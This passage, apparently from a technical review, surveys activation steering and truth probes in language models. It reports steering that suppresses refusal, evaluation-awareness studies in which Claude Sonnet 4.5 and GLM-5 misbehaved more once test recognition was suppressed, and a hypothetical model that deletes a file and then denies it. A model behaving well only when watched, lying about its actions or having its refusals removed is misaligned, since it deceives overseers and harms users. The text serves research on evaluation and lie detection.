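effectiveness = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

For example, if steering raises a score from 0.80 to 0.85, it closes 0.05/0.20 = 25% of the gap to a perfect score. If the target perspective has several tests, the result is the average across them. For refusal, the score is the share of harmful requests that the model answers, because the experiment tries to raise that share.

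*Entanglement* combines the changes d on all n tests outside the target perspective:

entanglement = √((d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²) / n)

Suppose a vector against hallucination changes a model's scores by −7 points for avoiding sycophancy, +5 for moral judgement and −1 for reasoning. Then:

entanglement = √((49 + 25 + 1) / 3) = √25 = 5

A plain average of the three changes would be only −1, because the gain would offset most of the loss. Squaring prevents this and gives more weight to large changes, but it also makes random changes in a model's answers raise the entanglement score instead of cancelling out. A severe side effect can still have little effect on the score when there are many tests. If one of 16 scores fell by 76 points and the others stayed the same, entanglement would be only 76/√16 = 19.

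The formula counts improvements as side effects too, so Siu and colleagues also calculated how much of the total comes from harmful changes. In the example, the two losses contribute 49 + 1 = 50 of the 75, or 67%.

### What steering changed

Steering worked best for suppressing refusal, where DIM and ACE had an effectiveness above 50% in Llama and Qwen. The effectiveness of steering against bias stayed below 20%, and steering against hallucination worked only for some models and methods. CAA and PCA improved Llama's accuracy on factual questions by roughly half, but no method had much effect on those questions in Gemma or Qwen.

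Some side effects were severe. Social behaviours worsened by up to 76%, and suppressing refusal lowered commonsense morality scores by up to 26%. Steering against hallucination shifted political answers by as much as 25% to the right or 28% to the left, depending on the model.

The averages are much smaller. The next table gives entanglement in percentage points, with the harmful share in brackets. It leaves out political opinions, since a change in either direction doesn't count as harm.

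| Perspective affected | Suppressing refusal | Reducing hallucination | Reducing bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social behaviours | 12.9 (99%) | 4.2 (62%) | 3.7 (67%) |
| Normative judgement | 9.7 (92%) | 6.9 (90%) | 3.4 (93%) |
| Epistemic integrity | 6.6 (30%) | 3.1 (61%) | 3.1 (76%) |
| Hallucination | 3.2 (72%) | – | 2.2 (52%) |
| Bias | 2.8 (88%) | 2.9 (83%) | – |
| Refusal | – | 0.8 (70%) | 0.7 (87%) |
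| Reasoning | 0.9 (93%) | 1.1 (91%) | 0.8 (85%) |

The first column shows the effects of removing a safeguard. The other two are more relevant to a developer who wants to make a model safer, and their side effects are smaller but still mostly harmful. The figures for bias may be low partly because those vectors had little effect on bias itself.

Across all the experiments in this analysis, 515 changes were harmful, 343 were beneficial and 132 scores stayed the same. Harmful changes made up 60% of the changes but 84% of the entanglement, so they were also larger on average.

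### Which side effects can a developer predict?

In all three models, reasoning hardly changed, whatever the researchers steered, and suppressing refusal made the models more sycophantic and more inclined to prolong conversations. In smaller Qwen models, too, suppressing refusal affected social behaviours most. A developer can reasonably expect these patterns in another model of similar size, though three models are a small sample.

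Other side effects depended on the model. Suppressing refusal made Llama much more biased and worse at moral judgement, but had a negligible effect on both in Qwen. Steering against intrinsic hallucination moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. In the side experiment on morality, two methods improved Llama's moral judgement but made it more biased.

The steering method mattered too. When Siu and colleagues steered Llama against extrinsic hallucination, PCA also reduced intrinsic hallucination, while CAA increased it. They suggest that superposition may explain such differences, since each model could pack its concepts together differently, but they did not test this.

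The political result needs some caution because, under standard steering, Llama gave an invalid answer to 67% of the political questions and Gemma to 35%. The researchers therefore compared the probabilities of the two permitted answers rather than what the models wrote. The shifts show that steering changed the models' preference between two options, but not necessarily the opinions they would express in conversation. The results for social behaviours are also less precise than they look. Each of those tests has about 110 prompts, so 11 changed answers move a score by 10 points, and the judge model agrees with people less well on them than on refusal.

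Even if side effects differ between models, a developer might be able to forecast them for one model. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) tried this with Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*. They steered about 50 behaviours in each model and had a judge model score the replies from 1 to 4 on 67 behaviours. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs of steered and scored behaviours showed a side effect, typically of 0.20 to 0.25 points.

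About 64% of the variation followed one pattern, in which replies became more elaborate or more terse. Steering a model toward deeper explanations, for instance, will probably also make it show more initiative. But the pattern left about half of the side effects largely unexplained, and safety-related behaviours were related to the other behaviours differently in the Gemma and Qwen families. This agrees with what Siu and colleagues found.

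Side effects were often asymmetric. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with side effects in both directions, 18–26% had opposite signs like this. Cosine similarity cannot predict these sign differences because it is the same whichever vector comes first. It explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and its best variant explained 23%. Vectors with a low cosine similarity to the refusal direction could still affect refusal. Kozlowski and colleagues found a closer link between cosines and side effects, but in a much simpler setting.

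Ong and colleagues therefore estimated what the intervening layers do to a vector. They ran the unsteered model on ordinary prompts and fitted a matrix W that predicts the activation a few layers after the steering point from the activation at that point. They also trained a probe r for each behaviour at the later layer. The forecast for a steering vector v is then

predicted side effect = (Wv) · r

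Suppose the vectors for thoroughness and disclosure are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the later probes for them are the same. If W turns the first vector into (1, 0.5) and the second into (−0.5, 1), adding the thoroughness vector raises disclosure by 0.5, and adding the disclosure vector lowers thoroughness by 0.5. The forecast gets the sign of both effects right even though the two vectors have a cosine of 0.

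Among the 10% of side effects that the method ranked as largest, it predicted the direction correctly in 68–78% of cases, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common direction. These tests covered only behaviours that the probes could recognize reliably. The forecasts can help a developer decide what to test first, but they would still get the direction of many large side effects wrong.

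### Steering only when the input calls for it

A vector can't change the reply to a prompt if the developer never applies it there. *Conditional steering* uses this to limit side effects. The developer computes a second vector c from prompts that need steering, chooses a threshold t, and applies

h' = h + αv if the cosine similarity of the prompt's activation and c is above t

h' = h otherwise

For example, with c = (0.6, 0.8) and t = 0.5, a prompt at (3, 4) has a cosine of 1 and gets the vector, while a prompt at (4, −3) has a cosine of 0 and does not. The same gate works with ablation.

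Siu and colleagues compared three versions: the standard one, one without the filter on disruptive settings, and one with the gate but without the filter. Removing the filter made steering against refusal and hallucination more effective, but often more than doubled entanglement. Adding the gate preserved the effectiveness on refusal and brought entanglement back to about the standard level. For hallucination, the gated version was usually the most effective of the three and added only a little entanglement.

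The gate did not work well for bias. Siu and colleagues say the bias questions resembled the ordinary instructions they used to set the threshold, so the gate opened too often. This is plausible for Gemma. But in Llama, the gate distinguished the two almost perfectly, with F1 scores (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) of at least 0.96 for implicit bias. The gate may instead have opened on the benchmark's other tests, many of which are multiple-choice like the bias questions.

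Even where the gate helps, it only changes how often the vector is applied, not its effects when applied. After conditional steering against intrinsic hallucination, Llama still became more willing to answer harmful requests, much more biased and worse at moral judgement. If a user uploads two contradictory reports and asks whether it would be wrong to hide one from a colleague, the contradiction should open the gate, and the vector could then affect the moral advice too. The benchmark mostly tests one behaviour per prompt, so it probably underestimates this problem.

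*Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) found that steering for harmless and apparently unrelated aims, such as a particular output format, can also weaken refusal.

### Steering as a tool for testing models

Developers also use steering to investigate a model before release. Side effects in these tests never reach users, but they can mislead researchers. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes the company's first pre-release evaluations to use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activations.

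One concern was that Sonnet 4.5 might behave well only because it recognized a test. According to Hua, the model became more aware of evaluations later in training, and sparse autoencoder directions related to evaluations became more active. Anthropic's researchers steered against these directions. They also steered with vectors computed from contrasting statements, such as that a scenario was fictional and that it was real. The model then mentioned less often that it might be in a test, and it sometimes misbehaved more. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* reports that misaligned behaviour rose by 0% to 8%.

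One explanation is that the model had been behaving well because it recognized the test, and the steering removed that reason. But the vector could also have made misbehaviour more likely as a side effect, just as vectors against hallucination changed political answers. Comparing the steered and unsteered models doesn't show which explanation is right, so researchers also need to test *control vectors*, which are unrelated to evaluations.

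A team at the UK AI Security Institute used such controls when it repeated a later version of the method, from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, on the open model GLM-5. The evaluation vectors came from contrasting texts about an evaluation with texts about real use, and the control vectors came from other contrasts. gentic.news reports that the controls had effects as large as those of the evaluation vectors. If so, the changes in GLM-5's behaviour are weak evidence of how recognizing a test affected it. The result shows why an increase from 0% to 8% is hard to interpret alone, although it does not refute the findings on Sonnet 4.5, which is a different model. The increase would be much more informative if a dozen unrelated vectors of the same length left the rate near 0%.

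Random vectors would probably be too weak a control here. Ong and colleagues found that random directions changed the judge's scores by only about 0.007 points, whereas vectors for real behaviours had dozens of side effects, so almost any meaningful vector would look special next to a random one. Vectors from other meaningful contrasts are a fairer control.

Anthropic continued this line of work with Claude Mythos Preview. According to Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, its researchers looked for signs in the model's activations that it recognized a test even when its output didn't mention one, then studied the effect of suppressing them. Their analysis of the model's misaligned behaviour also used emotion directions from work by Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Emotion directions need the same kind of controls. If steering towards an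 emotion changes how often a model misbehaves, researchers should check whether vectors for unrelated emotions or non-emotional topics change it as much.

### Do prompting and fine-tuning have fewer side effects?

Other methods of changing a model can also have side effects. Siu and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning on data unrelated to safety can make models less fair and more toxic, and that training on human feedback can make them more sycophantic. But they did not test prompting or fine-tuning on their benchmark, so their results cannot show whether steering has worse side effects.

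*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, including two kinds of prompting and two kinds of fine-tuning. A judge model scored how clearly each reply expressed a target concept, from 0 to 2. The study also measured side effects on fluency, relevance, knowledge, mathematics, refusal, bias and truthfulness. The next table shows some results for Gemma-2-2B on English prompts, with each adjustable method at the strength that gave its best overall score.

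| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by another model | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Fixed, simple instruction | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1.17 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| A-PSR, a trained steering method | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Difference in means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

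Supervised fine-tuning reduced relevance even more than A-PSR did, though its figures come from only 13 concepts instead of 50. The defender is therefore right about fine-tuning, at least on this measure. Some loss of relevance is unavoidable with any method, because a reply about pasta that has to mention bridges will be less relevant. But the better prompt achieved a large gain with little loss, so most of the damage from the other methods was avoidable.

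Difference in means did worst in this comparison. It had about a third of the effect of the better prompt, but lost more than twice as much relevance and almost 19 times as much fluency. A-PSR, which learns its direction by training and adjusts its strength at each token, had the strongest effect of any method in the table. Trained steering methods generally had a better balance of effects and side effects. SteeringSafety tested only simpler methods, so its figures may overstate the side effects of the best current ones.

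Yang, Jiang and colleagues put eleven side-effect measures on a common scale and averaged them. By this average, no steering method on either model had a stronger effect than the better prompt without also having more side effects. On the larger model, A-PSR raised the concept score by 1.30 points but worsened the side-effect average by 0.12. The average gives equal weight to fluency and to refusing harmful requests, which a safety team might weigh very differently. On individual measures, some steering methods did better than prompting.

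Weak steering also improved some scores unrelated to the target, and flipping the vector's sign removed or reversed these gains. General damage to the model would not depend on the sign, so the concepts must be linked to some extent. A better method of applying the vector might not remove side effects caused by this link.

The comparison applies less directly to safety because its 500 concepts came from a list of sparse autoencoder directions, not from behaviours such as honesty or sycophancy. Prompting may also do less well relative to steering on behaviours that models resist, as Kang and colleagues' results for refusal suggest. A prompt is also a poor substitute for steering in tests for evaluation awareness, because telling a model that it isn't in a test may make it more suspicious. For ordinary changes in behaviour, a developer should first try a well-written prompt, then compare its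 side effects with those of a steering vector that has an equally strong effect.

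## Does a truth direction survive "not", "and" and "or"?

In the middle layers of recent chat models, a truth direction computed from plain statements usually still works on statements with "not". In earlier layers, and in some models before chat training, it classifies true statements with "not" as false and false ones as true. The evidence on "and" and "or" is weaker, because the usual test can give a perfect score even if the activations don't reflect which of the two words a statement contains.

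Logical words are a clean test of whether a concept is reusable because the truth of a statement built with "not", "and" or "or" depends only on the truth of its parts. For example, if "Paris is in France" is true, "Paris is not in France" must be false. If a model represents truth as a reusable concept, a direction computed from affirmative statements should also classify negated statements correctly.

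### A direction that imitates truth

Early probes for truth handled negation poorly. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, trained small neural networks to recognize true statements from the activations of LLaMA-30B. These probes were 81–83% accurate on scientific facts, a topic left out of their training. On negated facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy was 37–41%, which is worse than guessing. When they added the plain facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data, accuracy on negated facts rose only to 53–60%. They concluded that the probes had learned something that merely correlates with truth in plain statements.

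Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, suggested what it might be. A model could represent how closely two things are associated, as Beijing and China are. Suppose an activation has two numbers, one for truth (1 or −1) and one for whether the city and country match (2 or −2):

| Statement | True? | Match? | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | Yes | (1, 2) |
| Paris is in Australia | No | No | (−1, −2) |
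| Paris is not in Australia | Yes | No | (1, −2) |
| Paris is not in France | No | Yes | (−1, 2) |

In the plain statements, truth and match always go together, so the difference in means between the true and the false one is (2, 4), which combines both but gives match more weight. On the negated statements, this direction gives −6 for the true one and 6 for the false one, so it classifies both wrongly. If we compute the difference from all four statements, match cancels out and leaves (2, 0), which classifies all four correctly.

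Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, turned this into a general account with two directions. Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, give the formula:

activation ≈ average + τt_G + τpt_P

Here τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction t_G works for both plain and negated statements, while t_P reverses under negation. In the table, τp is positive exactly when the city and country match, so t_P is the match direction for such statements. Bürger and colleagues used this formula to build a method that classified simple statements with 94% accuracy and detected lies in more realistic scenarios with 95% accuracy.

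According to the formula, true and false plain statements differ along t_G + t_P, and negated ones along t_G − t_P. If t_G and t_P are perpendicular, the dot product of these two sums is

|t_G|² − |t_P|²

The directions that separate true from false for plain and negated statements therefore oppose each other when t_P is longer than t_G, are perpendicular when the two are equally long, and roughly agree when t_G is longer. This matches what Marks and Tegmark saw in LLaMA-2-13B, where the directions for city statements and their negations were opposite in early layers, then perpendicular, and finally aligned.

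A direction could also separate true statements from false ones by tracking how probable the text is. In LLaMA-2-70B, the correlation between a city statement's probability and its truth was 0.85 for plain statements and −0.63 for negated ones. The second correlation is negative because the most likely country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the statement false. A direction that works on both kinds of statement therefore can't be tracking probability alone.

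### Which layers and models pass

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a separate probe at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They measured AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, guessing gives 0.5, and a probe that ranks every false statement above every true one has an AUROC of 0. From layer 4 onwards, probes trained on plain city statements were nearly perfect on other plain city statements. On the negated versions, the same probes had an AUROC of about 0 in layers 4 to 10, then recovered in the middle layers.

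The two directions account for this. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38% of the truth-related variation in the activations and t_G only about 10%. At layer 12 each explained about 33%, and in the middle layers t_G explained more than t_P. Bürger and colleagues had studied layer 12, so Poulis and colleagues think the two-dimensional pattern is a passing stage in the computation rather than a fixed property of truth in language models.

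Whether a truth probe generalizes to negated statements also depends on the model. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on the negations. The probes failed on every topic in Llama-2-7B, but succeeded on four in both Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, on five in Llama-3.1-70B, and on all six in its instruction-tuned version. From Llama-2-13B's chat version onwards, the choice among four kinds of probe made little difference. They attribute Levinstein and Herrmann's failure to the model rather than the probes.

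That conclusion is plausible, but the experiment has two weaknesses. Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success, so a barely useful probe could pass. They also used only one layer per model. In Llama-3.1-8B it was layer 12 or 13, close to where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions equally strong, so a probe a few layers later might have succeeded on the two failed topics.

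Probes can still fail beyond the early layers, though. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes failed on activations from the last nine layers of a 60-layer model, and the two base models with reversed probes described below were tested at two thirds of their depth. All four models that Poulis and colleagues tested were instruction-tuned, so the recovery in their middle layers may not hold for base models, which have only learned to predict text.

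A probe could rely on the wording of the statements instead of the model's knowledge. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) checked this by training classifiers on the words alone. When trained on plain and negated city statements and tested on negated Spanish translations, these classifiers scored 0.50, no better than guessing. Marks and Tegmark's probes had scored 0.96 in LLaMA-2-13B and 0.99 in LLaMA-2-70B. A direction trained on both plain and negated statements therefore carried over to a new topic, and the wording can't explain why.

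Probes generalize less well from "larger than" to "smaller than". Probes trained on statements such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" were only 7% accurate on "smaller than" statements in the 13-billion-parameter model and 55% accurate in the larger model. The classifier given only the words got all of the "smaller than" statements wrong, presumably because it had learned that statements beginning with a high number tend to be true, and the opposite holds for "smaller than".

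### "And", "or" and counting

Bao and colleagues also trained probes in Llama-3.1-8B on single facts, plain and negated, and tested them on pairs of facts joined by "and" or "or". Every probe had an AUROC above 0.5 on both kinds of pair, but "or" was clearly harder on three of the six topics. Poulis and colleagues also found that probes trained on single facts about cities worked well on two facts joined by "and".

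These results don't show that the activation reflects the connective, because a model that ignores it could also score well. Suppose a model adds 1 for each true fact and −1 for each false one. Two true facts give 2, one true and one false give 0, and two false facts give −2. With "and", true statements get 2 and false ones get 0 or −2, so AUROC is 1. With "or", true statements get 2 or 0 and false ones get −2, so AUROC is again 1. But "Paris is in France and Rome is in Spain" and "Paris is in France or Rome is in Spain" both get 0, although only the second is true. To test whether the activation reflects the connective, researchers would have to mix the two kinds of statement and use one cut-off for both. Negation is a stricter test because a model that ignores "not" would have an AUROC of 0 instead of 1.

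The models' own answers depend much more on the connective. Long and colleagues asked instruction-tuned models to label statements true or false, and the table shows how often they were right.

| Model | Plain | "Not" | "And" | "Or" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 94% | 93% | 53% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 98% | 98% | 95% | 90% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98% | 96% | 94% | 81% |
| Mistral-7B | 96% | 91% | 89% | 82% |
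| Qwen2.5-14B | 94% | 90% | 90% | 55% |

Llama-3.1-8B did little better than guessing on "or", even though the probes could distinguish many true "or" statements from false ones. This may be because the probes only needed to read the two facts, while the model had to combine them correctly. Mistral-7B did much better than Qwen2.5-14B, so model size can't be the whole explanation.

Truth directions are less reliable when a statement requires counting. Poulis and colleagues tested statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list. Probes worked well with two cities, where the model can treat the statement like one with "and". With five cities, a probe trained on such statements reached an AUROC of 0.82, but one trained on the two-city version reached only 0.57. Arithmetic gave a similar result: probes trained on sums with one operation did much worse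 on sums with two, and those trained on two operations scored below 0.65 on three. The harder statements were also longer, which could explain some of the decline. The probes also read only the final token, so they could have missed a result stored elsewhere.

All these studies applied "not" to single facts. Langedijk, Jumelet and Zuidema (2025), in *Propositional Logic for Probing Generalization in Neural Networks*, tested it on compounds. They trained small networks to find values that make a logical formula true, and left some combinations of operators out of the training data. The networks usually handled the missing combinations, but a standard transformer trained without any examples of "not" in front of, say, an "or" failed on even the simplest formulas of that kind. It had apparently learned a separate "not" for each operator. Giving the networks information about the structure of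 the formula helped in two of three cases. These networks had fewer than two million parameters, so a large language model trained on varied text may well do better. A good test would be to apply a truth direction to "It is not the case that Paris is in France and Rome is in Spain".

### Can a researcher steer "not" itself?

Adding a single vector can't negate both true and false statements. "Not" makes "Paris is in France" false and "Paris is in Australia" true, so it has to lower the truth reading for the first statement and raise it for the second. Adding the same vector to both activations changes both readings by the same amount. A model could store "not" as an added vector, but a later nonlinear step would have to combine it with the rest of the statement.

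*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found signs of such a step in Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Attention first copies information about "not" to the word it applies to. In the middle layers, it carries a representation of the whole phrase to the end of the prompt. For "not gas", this representation makes words such as "solid" more likely. The researchers found evidence of this in more than 80% of their examples. The models also made the negated word less likely, but that effect was smaller.

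If later layers combine "not" with whatever it applies to, adding one vector should negate many different sentences. Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues tested this in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (October 2026). They took 150 pairs of English sentences that differed only in negation, such as "We will not finish the chapter tonight" and "We will finish the chapter tonight", and subtracted the mean activation of the sentences without negation from that of the negated ones. While a model translated a new sentence, they added the resulting vector to the sentence's activations to insert a negation, or subtracted it to remove one. An edit counted as a success only if the translation changed in negation as intended, stayed in the right language, made sense and kept the rest of the content.

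The English vector worked on English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese sentences in all six models. It inserted a negation in 48–100% of cases and removed one in 77–99%, depending on the model and language, while random vectors almost never worked. Vectors computed separately in each language had cosine similarities of 0.48 to 0.82. In the three models that Nguyen and colleagues tested further, the English vector also worked at least 85% of the time on Russian, Hindi, Arabic and Indonesian. It was less reliable on longer, more natural sentences in Llama-3.1-8B, inserting a negation into only 58% of the Vietnamese ones.

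The vector affects more than the word "not". In 44 cases, a model had translated a negated Chinese sentence without an explicit negation, for example by using "unwilling". Subtracting the vector reversed the meaning in 68% of these cases, for example by changing "unwilling" to "want". This is good evidence that the models use a fairly general representation of negation, at least when they translate.

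The experiment has limits that matter for other uses. The added vector was two to six times as long as the average difference between a sentence and its negation, so the activations may have been unlike any that the model normally produces. In the longer sentences, the researchers added the vector only to the words of the main clause, so the researchers, not the vector, determined what was negated. They also measured the model's translation, not whether the model represented the sentence as true. A researcher could test the link with truth by adding the vector to the activations for "Paris is in France" and asking the model whether the statement is true.

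### When the answer ignores "not"

Adding "not" to a prompt can change a model's probabilities without changing its answer. Zhou and colleagues gave six models prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" and compared the probabilities of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer was more probable for only 45–58% of these prompts, compared with 92–97% of prompts without negation. Adding the negation shifted the probabilities toward the right answer in 95–98% of cases, but often not far enough to make it the more probable one.

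Zhou and colleagues trace many of the errors to attention in later layers, which promotes words that often appear near the negated one, such as "frog" after "amphibian". When they stopped the last token from attending to most of the prompt in those layers, accuracy on negated prompts rose from 45% to 66% in Mistral-7B and from 51% to 68% in Llama-3.1-8B. They chose the layer that gave the best result for each model, so the gains are probably somewhat inflated.

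In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) compared probes with models' answers to true-or-false questions, before and after instruction training. Four of the six base models had trouble with negated statements, though two of those four rarely answered "True" or "False" at all. The next table shows the other two, with Laubrock's scores converted to AUROC. *Fine-tuned* refers to the first stage of instruction training.

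| | OLMo 2 7B, base | OLMo 2 7B, fine-tuned | Apertus 1.5 8B, base | Apertus 1.5 8B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on negated statements | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Probe trained on plain statements | 0.18 | 0.69 | 0.16 | 0.98 |
| The model's own answers | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.27 | 1.00 |

The base version of OLMo 2 used the truth of the statements only weakly, and the base version of Apertus tended to swap true and false. The base versions of Qwen3 8B and OLMo 3 7B made neither error, so not all base models have these problems.

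Laubrock concludes that the models represented the truth of negated statements but read it out incorrectly. The probe results don't fully support the claim that the models represented it. In a set that contains only negated statements, the true ones are exactly those in which the city and country don't match. A probe can therefore score 1.00 by detecting whether they match and reversing the sign, even if the model never combines the match with "not". The probes trained on plain statements are more informative. In both base models, they misclassified most negated statements, as we would expect if they were detecting the match.

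Experiments that swapped activations between the two versions of each model also point to a missing step, at least in OLMo 2. Copying the fine-tuned model's layer 12 activations for the statement into the base model produced 82% of the improvement in answers, even though the base model's later layers were unchanged. Fine-tuning had therefore changed how OLMo 2 represented the statement. In Apertus, the improvement came mainly from activations at the tokens after the statement, which is closer to Laubrock's description of a change in how the model reads its representations.

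The same gap appeared in steering. Laubrock computed the direction that separates true from false negated statements and added it where the model produces its answer. This shifted both fine-tuned models' answers as intended, and by more than the control vectors did. It had no clear effect in the base models, even though a probe could read the direction perfectly.

### False denials

These failures matter for honesty because people often lie by denying something, and a model could too. Suppose a model deletes a user's file and then writes "I did not delete the file". A probe that detects whether the parts of a statement belong together would classify this lie as true, because the model, the deletion and the file do match. If the model had left the file alone, the same sentence would be true, but the probe would classify it as false.

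A developer can reduce this risk by computing the direction from equal numbers of plain and negated statements, in a layer where true and false statements separate in the same direction for both kinds, and then testing it on negated statements about new topics. This is just as important for steering, because a vector computed from plain statements alone is t_G + t_P, and adding it would push the model towards familiar associations as well as truth. Even a well-chosen direction might not change the answers, as in Laubrock's base models, so the developer also has to check what the model writes. There is not yet good evidence that one truth direction is enough for claims that involve "or", counts or several steps of reasoning.

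A truth direction that passes all these tests is not necessarily an honesty direction. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that chat training moves the representation of sycophancy away from those of other kinds of truth, so probes trained on factual statements fail to detect sycophantic answers. Training on all the kinds together produced a more general direction, but more training data does not guarantee generalization. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to detect lies that other models had told, and on unfamiliar kinds of lies they barely did better than models given only written instructions.

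## Does a concept direction keep its effect in new contexts?

A concept direction usually keeps its average effect when the wording of a prompt changes, but it has the opposite effect on many individual inputs, and a conversation can reverse its effect for a whole topic. The truth directions that failed on statements containing "not" were an early example of a failure to generalize. The best-documented success is the refusal direction, which works in many languages even when researchers compute it from English alone.

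### Some inputs move the wrong way

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, measured the effect of steering on individual inputs, whereas early work mostly reported averages. They steered Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat with Contrastive Activation Addition on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, most of them about a single trait or behaviour. For each question, they measured the log-odds of the answer that shows the behaviour, using seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, and fitted a straight line to log-odds against strength. The slope is the *steerability*.

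A steering vector can seem to work on average while making some answers worse. For example, if one unit of steering raises the log-odds by 2 for one question and lowers them by 1 for another, the average slope is still +0.5. Tan and colleagues call inputs like the second question *anti-steerable*. In several datasets, almost half of the inputs were anti-steerable.

Some of this variation came from the format of the questions. Tan and colleagues had shuffled the options so that the desired answer was A as often as B, which keeps a preference for one letter out of the vector. But the model was still easier to steer on one dataset when the desired answer was B, and on another when it was A.

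Tan and colleagues then tested the vectors in new contexts by adding an instruction to the system prompt or the user's message that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Behaviours that were easy to steer with the original prompts mostly remained so, with a rank correlation of 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen, but the effect was smaller on average. Vectors also transferred somewhat better between two settings if the unsteered model already behaved similarly in both. They point out that this is a problem for developers, who often steer a model because it does not normally behave as they want.

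Testing a vector on different kinds of prompt also gives evidence about the linear representation hypothesis. Any smooth curve looks straight up close, so a vector could work well near the prompts it came from even if the model's representation bends elsewhere.

### Predicting which behaviours steer well

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, ran similar tests on Llama-2-7B-Chat with 36 datasets. Steering shifted the model's output the wrong way for about a third of the inputs, with the share ranging from 3% in the best dataset to 50% in the worst. The training data partly explained the difference between datasets.

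For each training pair, the difference d_i is the activation for the answer that shows the behaviour minus the activation for the other answer. The steering vector s is the average of these differences. *Directional agreement* is the average cosine similarity between each d_i and s. If two pairs have differences (3, 1) and (3, −1), then s is (3, 0) and the agreement is 0.95. If the differences are (1, 3) and (1, −3), then s is (1, 0) and the agreement is 0.32, because most of each difference cancels out in the average and s describes neither pair well.

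Datasets with higher agreement had larger steering effects and fewer anti-steerable inputs. So did datasets in which the two groups of activations were well separated along s. Braun measures this separation as the distance between the two groups' average readings, divided by their typical spread:

d' = |mean₊ − mean₋| / √((variance₊ + variance₋) / 2)

If the averages are 1 and −1 and both groups have a standard deviation of 0.5, d' is 4 and the groups hardly overlap. With a standard deviation of 2, d' is 1 and they overlap a lot. Braun also found that the vectors for steerable behaviours stabilized with fewer training pairs. A developer can check all three signs before steering. Braun's thesis uses the same model and datasets as the 2025 paper, so it adds detail but is not an independent replication.

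Braun and colleagues computed steering vectors from the same questions in seven prompt formats, which differed in whether they included instructions, worked examples or the answer itself. The vectors steered about equally well, yet their cosine similarities ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, which is hard to reconcile with a single direction for each behaviour. Sampling noise cannot explain the differences, because with 200 or more pairs, vectors from the same format had a cosine above 0.99. Perhaps the vectors share a small component that produces most of the steering effect. This would be compatible with even the lowest similarity, since two unit vectors that each extend 0.26 along a common direction, and are otherwise perpendicular, have a cosine of 0.07.

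Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found no such predictor. They steered Llama-3.1-8B towards 50 behaviours and had a judge model score its written replies. The distance between the positive and negative examples had almost no correlation with the scores (−0.045). Unlike Braun, they did not divide the distance by the spread, so the two results do not directly conflict. Their scores also measured how strongly the replies showed the behaviour, not how much steering had changed them, so a behaviour that the model shows readily could score well even with a poor vector. Still, a predictor that works on multiple-choice questions may not work on free text.

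The kind of behaviour being steered mattered more. On a scale from 0 to 100, steering scored slightly higher than prompting the same model for personality traits (90.8 against 87.9) but much lower for imitating public figures (51.4 against 89.1). A model imitating Marie Curie needs different facts about her life for different questions, and a fixed vector is unlikely to supply them.

### A conversation that reverses the facts

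All these inputs were short. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tracked a factuality direction over longer conversations, mainly in Gemma 3 27B. They wrote yes-or-no questions about basic science and the model itself, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" They gave the model each question with each possible answer, recorded the activation at the word "Yes" or "No", and trained a linear probe to predict from it whether the answer was factual. Because they supplied the answers, they could see how the model represented answers it would not have given.

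They tracked the direction over a conversation with a *margin score*, which is the probe's score for the factual answer minus its score for the false one, summed over all questions. If the factual answer to the question about sound, "No", scores 3 and the false answer, "Yes", scores −2, the question contributes 5. If a conversation changes these scores to −1 and 2, the question contributes −3, and the probe now classifies the false answer as the more factual one.

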